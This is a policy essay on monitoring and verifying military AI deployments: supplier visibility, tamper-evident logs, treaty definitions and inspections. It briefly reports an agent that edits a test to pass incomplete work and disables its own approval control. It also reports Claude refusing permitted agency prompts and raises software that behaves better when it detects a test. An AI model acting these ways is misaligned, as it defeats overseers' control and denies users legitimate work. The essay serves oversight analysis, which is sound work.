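Anthropic told the courts that it can't see or control its models once they are on the Pentagon's systems. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes a declaration by Anthropic executive Thiyagu Ramasamy that the company has no back door or "remote 'kill switch'". Its staff can't log in to change or disable a model during an operation, and can't read the prompts. Any update needs approval from the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company repeated the main points to the appeals court in Washington.

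The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. A deployed Claude model doesn't change until someone replaces it with a new one, which the cloud provider and the Pentagon test first. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The company's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were therefore purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and no direct way to learn that someone had broken them.

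The Pentagon had accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage operations, so the company had a reason to stress how little it could see. But the government later backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access, which makes the company's account credible. That account also supports OpenAI's criticism that other AI companies had relied mainly on usage policies in national security work.

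### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon objects to any supplier acting as a check. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the California court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

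The general worry is still reasonable. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. A unit under fire can't wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can.

The appeals court sided with the Pentagon. In *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Huamani (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing authorised work. Anthropic wouldn't need access after delivery to do this, because trained refusals are part of the weights and remain even on an air-gapped network. But the company wouldn't learn that the model had refused anything, so this form of control gives an inspector no evidence of what the military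 tried to do.

The Pentagon's objection is hard to reconcile with its OpenAI agreement. If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, OpenAI has more practical power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. If they only raise alerts, OpenAI would discover a violation after it happened. The company's published account doesn't make clear which they do.

Suppliers also have commercial reasons not to examine a large customer's activities too closely. Biddle reports that the 2025 contracts asked the companies to forecast risks from future models so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that the terms have engineers working "in lockstep" with the Pentagon. These engineers would know a lot about how the military uses the models, but they would be reporting on their company's customer.

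### Models that no company hosts

When a military or a hacking group runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can see the prompts. Lee describes two cases from 2026 that suggest how much this matters. In August, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 said that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open models. In the July attack on Taiwan's government, up to eight agents running on open-source scaffolds compromised at least 85 accounts. Dream, the Israeli firm that analysed the attack, couldn't determine which model the agents used, though it may have been open-weight.

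Lee argues that Chinese AI makes attacks harder to trace because the companies behind it don't report misuse. But hosted services and downloaded models need different remedies. DeepSeek has records of requests sent to its own service, which a duty to report could in principle bring to light, but it has nothing to report when a group downloads the weights. In describing TeamT5's findings, Lee doesn't say which of these the groups did.

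Defenders can still find hackers without a provider's help. TeamT5 watched these groups from outside, and on August 26 the US Justice Department seized the domains behind QScan, a scanning platform built by a Chinese contractor group. The group's company had clients including the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The seizure was possible because QScan's machines reported to central domains.

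Strike planning leaves far fewer traces than hacking. A hacker has to send traffic to the victim's network, but a military headquarters could run an open model for months on computers with no outside connection. The first outside evidence might be a destroyed bridge, and outsiders couldn't tell from the damage whether a model had helped plan the attack.

### Would a rival believe the company?

Suppose two countries agree to keep a person in charge of every strike, and each relies on the other's AI companies to report violations. Let $p$ be the probability, before any reports, that the other country is breaking the rule, and $r$ the probability that its companies would report it. If they never make false reports, the probability of a violation after they have reported nothing is

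$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 0.9$, silence lowers the probability to 4%, which is quite reassuring. With $r = 0.1$, silence lowers it only to 28%.

A rival would have good reason to assume a low $r$, because the company would have to see the violation, recognise it and then tell a foreign government. On an air-gapped network, the company sees almost nothing. In a classified cloud, its cleared staff might see the violation, but they would generally commit a crime by describing it to a rival.

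They might also fear for the company. In his memo justifying Anthropic's designation, Michael complained that its leadership had "questioned the use of their technology" during active operations. He later said this referred to one executive's comment to a software vendor. The court record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use. A formal report to a foreign government seems unlikely if one comment to a vendor could count against a company.

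If a company accused its own government, the accusation would be much more believable than silence, because the company would suffer serious consequences for making it. Accusations against a rival government are less believable. Beijing can dismiss Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 as an American company helping Washington, and Washington would presumably treat a similar report from DeepSeek the same way.

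### Logs that are hard to rewrite

Countries could rely less on companies' honesty if nobody could quietly alter the logs. One standard method is a hash chain, in which each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If $d_i$ is the $i$th record and $\Vert$ means joining two pieces of data, then

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, d_i).$$

Every midnight, the headquarters would send the latest 32-byte hash to the other country. If someone later deleted Tuesday's request about the bridge, the hashes recalculated from that point on would no longer match the ones the other country had received. The hashes wouldn't reveal the requests, as long as each record included a random number to stop the other country from confirming guesses about its contents. After a disputed strike, the two countries could open one day's log to an agreed investigator, who could confirm that nobody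 had rewritten it after that day's hash was sent.

A hash chain can't detect a request that nobody logged, or an entry that was false from the start, such as a script's approval recorded as an officer's. An independent device on the cable to the model could catch unlogged requests, but both countries would have to trust its hardware. The network taps that Baker and colleagues propose have the same problem.

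A more modest option would use Claude Gov's risk scores to give an independent body a daily count of high-risk prompts without showing it the prompts. But language-model use on Maven surged during the Iran war, and a similar jump in the daily count could warn an enemy of an attack. Sending the counts months late would reduce that danger but make them useless for stopping a violation in progress.

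Both kinds of log cover only requests that pass through the monitored system. The headquarters could keep an accurate log of its commercial model and use a separate open-weight model to plan the strikes it wanted to hide.

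## How an agreement could define what it covers

A headquarters that logs one model honestly and plans its secret strikes with another would violate an agreement that covered both, but not one that covered only the first. What counts as a violation depends on the covered object, which negotiators could define as:

- a model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power
- a model that shows certain abilities in tests
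- a system that its provider intends for military use
- a system with certain connections and permissions
- conduct, such as a strike that no person decided on, whatever the tools

Legal texts along all five lines exist, though their drafters mostly had civilian products or autonomous weapons in mind.

### Training compute and tested abilities

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products, combines the first two. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if evaluations show it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations.

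A count of operations is easy to apply because nobody has to agree on a test and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a rough guide to risk. Scher and Thiergart call the size of a training run only "sometimes a proxy for risk", and the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The draft US-China treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets its threshold at $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU figure. The treaty would forbid crossing its threshold, whereas the EU imposes extra duties on models that cross its own.

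Under the capability definition in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a model has high-impact capabilities only if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and the Commission expects the set of models with systemic risk to change over time. This suits product law better than arms control, because a model that can plan an air campaign is still useful to an air force after a better one comes out. An arms agreement would need a fixed test, such as breaking into a particular simulated network in at least five of ten attempts. It would also have to name the scaffold for the test, because the scaffold affects the score.

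### Intended purpose

The AI Act defines systems separately from models. Under Recital 97, part of the law's preamble, a model is an essential component that becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

According to the text in AGORA, the *EU AI Act* (2024) doesn't apply to AI systems "used with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also leaves out national defence.

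An arms agreement could use the wording of the EU Act's exclusion to cover exactly the systems that the Act leaves out. The words "with or without modification" would help, because a headquarters would be covered even if it had changed nothing. "Exclusively" would be a serious loophole, because the air force could lend its strike planner to a flood-relief agency for one day a year and the system would no longer be exclusively military.

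It also matters who states the purpose. Under the Act, a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, even if the system is for its own use. The air force would therefore be the provider of its own assistant, and whether the agreement applied would depend on the purpose stated in the air force's own paperwork.

Even honest governments would have trouble, because national security is hard to tell from public security, as Verfassungsblog describes. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* cites Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, who notes that some European companies both develop military AI and supply law enforcement.

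The EU's military exclusion mentions only systems, while a separate exemption for scientific research mentions both systems and models. Read literally, this means that a company selling a general-purpose model in Europe keeps its duties for that model even when an air force builds a targeting system on it. It is less clear whether those duties apply to a model that the company supplies only to a military.

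### Connections and permissions

The UN talks on autonomous weapons rejected purpose as the test for what an agreement covers. A group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states, adopted a report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later reported the adoption to a UN meeting (United Nations, 2026).

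Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ...". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by an operator.

Before the group adopted the report, the chair noted that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. He also explained that a system still counts as autonomous if officers name only a category of target, such as missile launchers, and the system selects which ones to attack. Drones sent to search an area and attack any launcher they recognised would therefore be covered.

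The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 takes a similar approach. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and it exempts cyber tools. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* describes it as an internal directive that requires senior review of certain autonomous weapons. The directive binds no other country, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

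Neither text covers the invented strike-planning assistant, because officers approve the targets and pilots release the weapons. An agreement could reach it with two lists. Let $R$ be everything a system can read or connect to, and $P$ the actions it may take. If $R^*$ and $P^*$ are the agreement's lists of sensitive connections and actions, the agreement covers the system when

$$R \cap R^* \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P \cap P^* \neq \varnothing,$$

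meaning that the system has at least one item from each list. $R^*$ might contain target files, weapon controls and other people's computer networks, and $P^*$ might contain proposing, ordering or carrying out an attack.

### Conduct, whatever the tool

The experts' texts also contain rules that don't depend on a definition of technology. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the September report has replaced, applies the law of war "regardless of the technology used" and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Like the 2019 guiding principles, it keeps people responsible.

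Such a rule doesn't have to define a scaffold, but it still has to define the conduct. "Context-appropriate" could describe an officer who studies each target or one who approves a list of targets in the morning. Turkey joined the September consensus on the understanding that the references to human judgement and control create no new legal standards and don't require constant direct control.

The September definition is not yet law. In November 2026, the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and gave the experts two more years to draft an instrument, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The members will decide later whether it should be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules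 on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia wouldn't accept even the word "negotiate", so the mandate is to "elaborate" an instrument.

### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four cases. "Yes" means the agreement would apply, not that it would ban anything. The compute line is the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, and the capability test measures how well the bare model can plan strikes and hack. The purpose definition covers any system that its provider intends for military use, and the connections definition uses the two lists above. The conduct rule requires a person to decide on each strike and forbids states from hacking civilian companies.

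| Definition | Unmodified model linked to a target database | Fine-tuned model that only answers questions about manuals | Platform whose model someone removes before inspection | State hacker using a public service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, if the model is large enough | Only if its base model is large enough | No | The company's model, not the hacker |
| Tested capabilities | Only if the bare model passes | Probably not | No | The company's model, if it passes |
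| Intended purpose | Yes, if the air force is honest | Yes | Yes, if an empty platform still counts | Not the service |
| Connections and permissions | Yes | No | Depends on the wording | Yes, but also honest security testers |
| Conduct | The strike, not the assistant | No | Any later strike | Yes |

Both model definitions treat the first case, the strike-planning headquarters, the same as the hospital. A capability test could miss the headquarters if the bare model plans poorly without the target files. The connections definition separates the two because the hospital's assistant can't read target files or propose an attack. Under the conduct rule, the headquarters' assistant may draft any number of plans, provided that a person decides on each strike.

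The second case resembles EdgeRunner 20B, apart from any added tools. Fine-tuning typically adds less than 1% to the original training compute, so a model trained with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations would use no more than about $4.04 \times 10^{24}$ in total, still well below the line. A capability test would need careful design, because an ordinary commercial model might do about as well as the military one on questions of military knowledge, as GPT-5 did against EdgeRunner. The purpose definition covers the model even if soldiers only ask it how to treat burns. The two lists exclude it until someone connects it to target files and lets it propose attacks, which seems right, since that is when it becomes dangerous.

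If the model is removed, neither model definition works, because inspectors have nothing to count or test at the site. An EU-style system definition could fail too, because the Act's "AI system" must infer from its input how to produce outputs, and a platform without its model may have nothing left that infers. Under the two lists, the target database and the permissions are still there, but no model is there to use them.

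Negotiators could fix this by covering any platform that could regain the listed functions within, say, 30 days. New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers similarly included launchers with no missile inside. A 30-day rule would cover a headquarters that could reinstall its model in an afternoon. It might also cover a half-finished civilian platform with the right database connection, although such platforms are probably rare.

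The hacker in the fourth case has no weights, so a model definition would put duties on the company that runs the service. That could be useful because the company can see the prompts. The company's intended purpose for the service is probably programming or office work. The AI Act also has a category of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which an agreement could borrow to make the company guard against hacking without calling its service a military system. The hacker's scaffold is intended for espionage, but the hacker is unlikely to write that down.

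The two lists cover the hacker's scaffold because it can reach other people's networks and carry out attacks. They also cover the same scaffold when a security firm runs it, unless the agreement adds a rule about conduct that exempts anyone who has the network owner's permission. Neither existing weapons text would apply, since the UN definition requires loss of life and the Pentagon directive leaves out cyber tools.

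A conduct rule fits hacking best, but it has to name the forbidden acts. In 2015, the United States and China promised not to support hacking that steals trade secrets for commercial advantage, but the promise did not cover ordinary spying. A group like GTG-1002 could therefore argue that its hacking was ordinary spying.

### Logistics, medicine and translation

An agreement that covered every system with a military purpose would mostly cover office work. It would include the saline assistant in a military hospital, software that orders spare tyres and the saved set-ups on GenAI.mil that fill in travel forms. Inspectors would receive so many declarations that they would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

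The two lists avoid most of this only if a system must have an item from each to be covered. Suppose an armed force runs 1,000 assistants, of which 300 can read something on the first list, 60 may do something on the second, and 40 are in both groups. An agreement that requires both would cover 40 systems, while one that requires either would cover $300 + 60 - 40 = 320$. The extra 280 might include a program that counts missiles in a warehouse and another that uses unit positions to plan medical evacuations.

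The stricter rule misses some systems that affect strikes. A translation assistant may read intercepted radio messages but have no permission to propose an attack. If it mistranslates "we left the school" as "we left for the school", the strike planner could recommend attacking a school full of children. Adding translation to the second list would cover this assistant and every other translator that reads intercepted messages. That would burden intelligence work only modestly, but the same reasoning applies to summarising, searching and image labelling, so the list could soon cover most of what language models do.

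Defining coverage by autonomy would leave out much more. An agreement limited to weapons that act "without intervention by a human being" wouldn't cover Maven as the Pentagon describes it, with a person approving each target. It therefore wouldn't address the speed and scale that worry Maven's critics.

### Moving the boundary

A state could also comply by rearranging its system so that some components fall outside the definition. The UN experts' earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components, which Sari takes to mean components the weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the definition would not cover the station.

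The chair said that the newer phrase, "operating together", means the same thing and avoids terms that delegations might understand differently. Sari doubts this. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the software that confirms it and the weapon that attacks it can change from one strike to the next, so it may be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon.

The difference matters for language models in the cloud. Suppose a model chooses a search area and dispatches drones that can then hunt launchers without it. Under the older wording, a state could argue that the model isn't part of the weapon because the drones work without it. The newer wording probably covers the model, at least while it is sending commands. But it could also cover the weather station, and Sari notes that states might then have to legally review such equipment as new weapons under Additional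 Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

A state can also replace a connection with a person. If an agreement covers systems linked to a target database, the headquarters could disconnect the database and have a clerk paste the files into a chat window. This would be slower, but many GenAI.mil users already work this way. The agreement could instead treat two components as one system whenever the output of one regularly reaches the other, whether through a cable or a person. That would cover the clerk's workaround but make the system's boundary harder to find, because copying by hand doesn't appear in a network diagram.

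Small changes can move a system across the boundary over several months. In the December 2025 draft, states were asked to review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that edits a test to accept incomplete work, gives a new tool permission to write files and then turns off the approval that governed the tool. Each step might look minor, but together they remove most of the control over the agent. A rule about significant changes should therefore require comparing the system with the version last declared, not with the previous day's version.

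### Duties on both the model and the system

Each definition misses at least one of the four cases, so an agreement could combine the definitions. The AI Act already does this for civilian products. Under Recital 97, when a company builds its own general-purpose model into a system it sells, the duties for the model still apply alongside those for the system.

An arms agreement with the same structure might require companies to register models above a compute line, test whether they can hack or plan strikes, and watch for state hackers on their services. Armed forces would declare systems that meet the two-list definition, including platforms whose model is temporarily missing. A conduct rule would apply to every strike, including those planned with undeclared tools.

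This combination handles the four cases fairly well. The headquarters has to declare its assistant, but the hospital doesn't. The manuals model needs no declaration until someone connects it to something sensitive, and removing a model no longer ends the duty to declare the platform. The hacker's provider has to look for misuse, and the hacker's government has promised not to commit it. The main gap is a small open-weight model in a system that the state never declares. The agreement would cover that system on paper, but inspectors would still have to find it.

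Most of the work would be in checking and declaring systems. According to the European Commission, only a handful of companies currently develop models with systemic risk, so registering models is manageable. The War Department has counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil alone. Checking 200,000 agents against the two lists at one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, or less than two years of work for one person. Full declarations for all of them, at an hour each, would take 200,000 hours. The lists therefore need to be short and clear enough for a clerk or a simple program to apply.

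The harder objection is intrusion, because companies would have to reveal something about their training and tests, and armed forces would have to reveal which systems can reach targets and what each may do without approval. Turkey accepted the September report on the understanding that it wouldn't require anyone to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. The December draft only encouraged states to exchange their legal review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Declaring permissions would go considerably further than either.

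More layers also give governments more to reject. JURIST reports that a campaign group counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Those states could write a layered agreement among themselves, but without the United States, the agreement's rules on systems wouldn't apply to Maven, and most of the companies with the leading models would be outside the agreement.

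## Declaring and inspecting military deployments

An agreement that covers whole systems would require armed forces to declare what they run and someone to be able to check those declarations. One entry could be the model's fingerprint, which would reveal a change of model, like the one on Maven in 2026. Most of what a rival would want to know, however, would be in the other entries.

### What a state could declare

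| Declared item | How an inspector could check it | How a state could hide the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Read contracts, manuals and training courses | Describe a targeting platform as office software |
| Links to weapons and sensors | List the tools the model can call and trace the cables | Send orders through a harmless-looking program |
| Actions that need human approval | Try them without approval, then sample the logs | Change the setting after the visit |
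| Numbers of sites and users | Compare logins, licences and building plans | Share accounts or leave out a site |
| Test procedures | Re-run a declared test | Test a different version from the one in use |
| Incidents | Compare reports with satellite images, news and witnesses | Blame a person or an old record |

The approval rules are probably the most valuable entry, because they determine what the software can do before anyone stops it, but they are also the easiest to change. User numbers are less sensitive but go out of date quickly. If the Pentagon had declared the number of Maven users in January 2026, that figure would have been about half the true number by September.

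Which events a military reports depends on how the agreement defines an incident. A military could attribute a strike like the one on the school in Minab to an old intelligence record and leave it out of its AI incident reports. The agreement would have to require reports of any serious error involving a declared system, whichever component was at fault.

### Three days at the headquarters

Suppose the invented air force's strike-planning assistant has grown into a targeting platform with 400 users at two sites. The air force has declared that the language model can call 60 tools, that four of them can send an order to a weapon, and that an officer must approve every use of those four. A rival country sends five inspectors for three days.

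The inspectors start with documents. The host gives them the user manual, the network diagram and the training course for officers who approve strikes, with target types and weapon ranges blacked out. The declaration that an officer approves every strike is still literally true, but one training slide shows the inspectors a button that approves a list of up to 20 targets at once.

On the second morning, the host demonstrates the platform on dummy data about a made-up country. The inspectors ask for a strike on a bridge. The model drafts a plan and calls one of the four weapon tools. The order then waits in a queue for approval. An inspector logs in as a clerk and tries to approve it, but the software blocks the attempt.

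The demonstration gives inspectors good evidence about the copy they are shown. But the host runs it on a separate machine, because a fake target in the live system could lead to a real missile launch. The inspectors must still establish whether the live machine runs the same software. Even if it does, the software might detect the made-up country and behave better than usual. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while a test was running.

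In the afternoon, the inspectors examine the permissions and tool connections. The host prints a list of all 60 tools, with codes in place of names, and marks the four that reach weapons. The inspectors pick ten of the other 56 at random and ask what each one does. If the host has hidden one weapon tool among the 56, they have an 18% chance of picking it, and even then the host can lie about what it does. A tool that seems only to file a draft plan might pass the plan to a second program that orders the strike. To rule that out, the inspectors would have to trace its connection to the computer at the other end. The host refuses because that computer holds the next day's flying schedule.

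On the third day, the inspectors check the approval log, which lists 4,000 strikes since the last visit. They choose 150 at random. For each strike, the host shows when the plan appeared, when an officer approved it, and a code identifying the officer, but withholds the target. Several entries have the same officer and were approved in the same second, so the inspectors can estimate how often officers use the button that approves 20 targets at once.

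False entries are harder to find. Suppose a share $q$ of the entries are false, such as a script's approval recorded as an officer's, and the inspectors recognise a false entry with probability $d$ when they see one. If they sample $n$ entries, their chance of catching at least one is about

$$1-(1-qd)^n.$$

With $q = 0.02$ and $n = 150$, the chance is 95% if they recognise every false entry, but only 26% if they recognise one in ten. A script that waits a believable time before approving would keep $d$ low. Interviewing some of the officers whose codes appear in the sample might raise $d$, unless the air force had coached those officers.

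### A sealed record of the configuration

Before they leave, the inspectors want a record that they can compare with the platform on their next visit. The host won't let them copy the configuration, but it can give them a sealed record of it, made with a method called a Merkle tree. The host splits the configuration into items, such as the approval rule for one tool, the standing instructions or the fingerprint of the model, and hashes each item together with a random number. It then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until one 32-byte string is left, which the inspectors take home.

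With 1,024 items, there are ten rounds of pairing, so the host can later open any one item and prove that it was in the record by supplying ten other hashes, without revealing the other 1,023 items. The host can also seal the demonstration machine with the same random numbers, and matching hashes would show which parts of the two machines are the same.

The inspectors can watch the host run the hashing program, but they have to trust the live machine to read its own files correctly. A doctored machine could supply the hashes of a harmless configuration while running another. Chip-based checks have the same hardware problem, although here it involves a few servers rather than a data centre.

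### Managed access

Arms control has long had to allow for a host country's legitimate secrets. Under managed access, the host may shield parts of a site as long as it still answers the agreed questions. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, lets any member request a short-notice inspection of a suspect site on another member's territory. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. If it refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. No member requested one of these inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, so the procedure remains largely theoretical.

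New START, the expired nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provides a more practical example. The inspected country could cover the warheads on a missile. Inspectors counted the covered shapes, so they learned how many warheads the missile carried without seeing their design.

Inspectors can check the permissions list in a similar way. The host hides the tools' names, and a short program that both sides can read reports only how many weapon tools lack an approval rule. This check is much easier to automate than judging whether a prompt breaks an agreement, because permissions are already in a fixed format.

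But the program has to rely on the host's labels. New START's inspectors could use a radiation detector to check that an object the host called non-nuclear was non-nuclear. No instrument can check that a tool called `file_draft_plan` does what its name says. The chemical treaty also lets a host log off its computer systems during a visit. That may be a minor inconvenience at a chemical plant, but it would end the inspection at the headquarters.

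Managed access also makes it harder to punish obstruction. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption would be unfair if the agreement gave the host a right to protect its flying schedule. The host should at least have to offer a substitute, such as letting inspectors watch the second program receive a dummy plan and do nothing with it. If it refused every substitute, inspectors would have better grounds for suspicion.

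### After the inspectors leave

Suppose the platform gets one update a week on average, at irregular times, and one update in ten changes a permission or a connection. The chance that the permissions and connections are still as the inspectors found them after $t$ weeks is

$$e^{-0.1t},$$

which is 90% after one week and 27% after 13. A change made to cheat could take a few minutes, and the host could reverse it before the next visit.

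Any update changes the sealed string, so a new string is no evidence of cheating. This would matter much less if the air force sent the other country a new string every night, as with the logs of requests. At the next visit, the inspectors would ask it to open the four approval rules for each of the 91 nights since the previous visit. That is 364 small disclosures, which a program could check in seconds.

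This leaves the air force three ways to cheat. It could switch the approvals off and back on within the same day, tamper with the hashing, or run a second, undeclared platform. The second platform is the most worrying, since it could run on too few chips for the chip-based checks to detect. Finding it would depend mostly on spies, defectors and whistleblowers.

### What governments have agreed so far

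No government has accepted inspections like these for military AI. The main international initiatives up to late 2026 include no verification, and most are at best confidence-building measures, which Fujimoto and Benz define as measures that reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of agreed limits. They suggest it may be too early for AI arms control, and cite a 2020 proposal by Horowitz and colleagues for the leading AI countries to begin with confidence-building measures.

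In June 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a first report on military AI beyond autonomous weapons, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (United Nations, 2025). Only 31 states submitted views for it, compared with 73 for a similar report on autonomous weapons a year earlier, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Many of the 31 wanted rules based on how armed forces apply AI rather than on the technology itself, an approach that suits declaring deployments better than inspecting weights. Guterres encouraged states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures at the regional level.

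That December, the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold talks on the report, with Russia and the United States among the five opposed. The resolution, as quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), provided for three days of informal exchanges and a written factual summary. The exchanges took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that participants considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. They reached no consensus, and Russia's representative adamantly opposed anything binding. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), sees the meeting as a possible start for a permanent forum but expects the great powers' reluctance to be an obstacle.

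In a separate vote on nuclear weapons, recorded by the United Nations, 118 states demanded human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Nine voted against, among them the United States, Russia, Britain and France. The United States had joined China in affirming human control over nuclear use a year earlier, so a vote against doesn't establish opposition to human control. The result does suggest that states can agree on the principle more easily than on a text.

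The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) run alongside the UN talks. GCSP's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* (2026) lists summits in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The third ended with recommendations that included assessing the risks of military AI in more detail. Only 35 of the 80 states signed them, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. States that wouldn't sign a recommendation to study the risks are unlikely to let foreign inspectors sample their approval logs.

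### The US-China incident channel

The agreement most likely to matter in a crisis is the one the United States and China announced after their September 2026 summit. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which are nearly identical.

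On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each alert the other to serious incidents. These accounts mention no provision for declaring military systems or checking what the other side reports. Testing models before release wouldn't cover the databases, tools and permissions that a military adds later.

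A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent wanted prompt warnings about serious incidents involving a country's own models. If the headquarters' platform recommended bombing a foreign ship because of a day-old position report, the model would have worked correctly, so an official could decide in good faith that no model was at fault and send no warning. An alert threshold based on what happened to the ship would avoid this.

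The US-based Asia Society raised a broader objection while the talks were still in preparation. Its paper *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise a response. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes the related argument that the two capitals need a habit of talking before anything goes wrong. An official who has never spoken to their counterpart would have little basis for judging whether a warning was sincere.

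### Whether partial checks are worth having

Fujimoto and Benz make the sceptics' best argument, that AI has no counterpart to the neutron measurements used to tell Soviet missiles apart. The inspection of the headquarters supports this argument, because almost everything the inspectors saw came from the host's own computers, and the host wouldn't open the connection they most needed to follow.

Some physical evidence does exist outside the computers, because an air force can't easily hide its strikes. If the rival's satellites and other intelligence count 4,300 strikes while the log contains 4,000 approvals, the air force has 300 strikes to explain. Those might have come from an undeclared platform or from officers planning on paper, so the mismatch wouldn't prove a violation, but inspectors would know where to look.

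Repeating a weak inspection also makes it more likely to catch continuing cheating. If one inspection has a 26% chance of finding a false approval, four independent inspections have a 70% chance of finding at least one. A host who had fooled the inspectors once would probably know how to do it again, so the true chance would be lower. Declarations help too, because an officer who knows what the air force has promised can recognise a breach and report it.

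Partial checks would not stop an air force from switching off human approvals on the first day of a war. A clean inspection report could then do harm if it had persuaded the other side to lower its guard. Partial checks therefore suit rules that a state would gain little from breaking unless it did so for months, such as a limit on how many platforms can reach weapons. They are a poor basis for any defence plan that assumes the enemy's software will always wait for human approval.

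Governments may be unwilling to provide even partial transparency. In November 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees Maven removed all but two of its leaders' names from its website. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that spokespeople wouldn't confirm who directed Maven. A military that won't tell its own public who runs a program seems unlikely to give a rival a list of its tools. A confidential exchange might still be possible, since the United States and Russia exchanged more detail under New START than they published.

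Countries that buy military AI have more immediate leverage than rivals do. Arguello's brief *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, based on remarks at the Geneva exchanges, proposes that states consider auditability and incident communication when they procure these systems. A buyer could make access to the logs and tool connections a condition of the contract, and would then see far more than a visiting rival. Such access could reveal a supplier's undeclared changes, but it would not stop a buyer from dropping human approval.

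Incident reporting needs the least trust, because a country that has caused an accident wants the other side to know about it. That country may struggle to be believed, and the sealed records could help. After the platform's mistaken strike on the ship, the air force could use the channel to send its warning, then open the previous night's approval rules and the old position report. If these matched the string it had already sent, the other country would know that nobody had invented them after the strike. The records wouldn't prove that the officer who approved the strike had believed the report.
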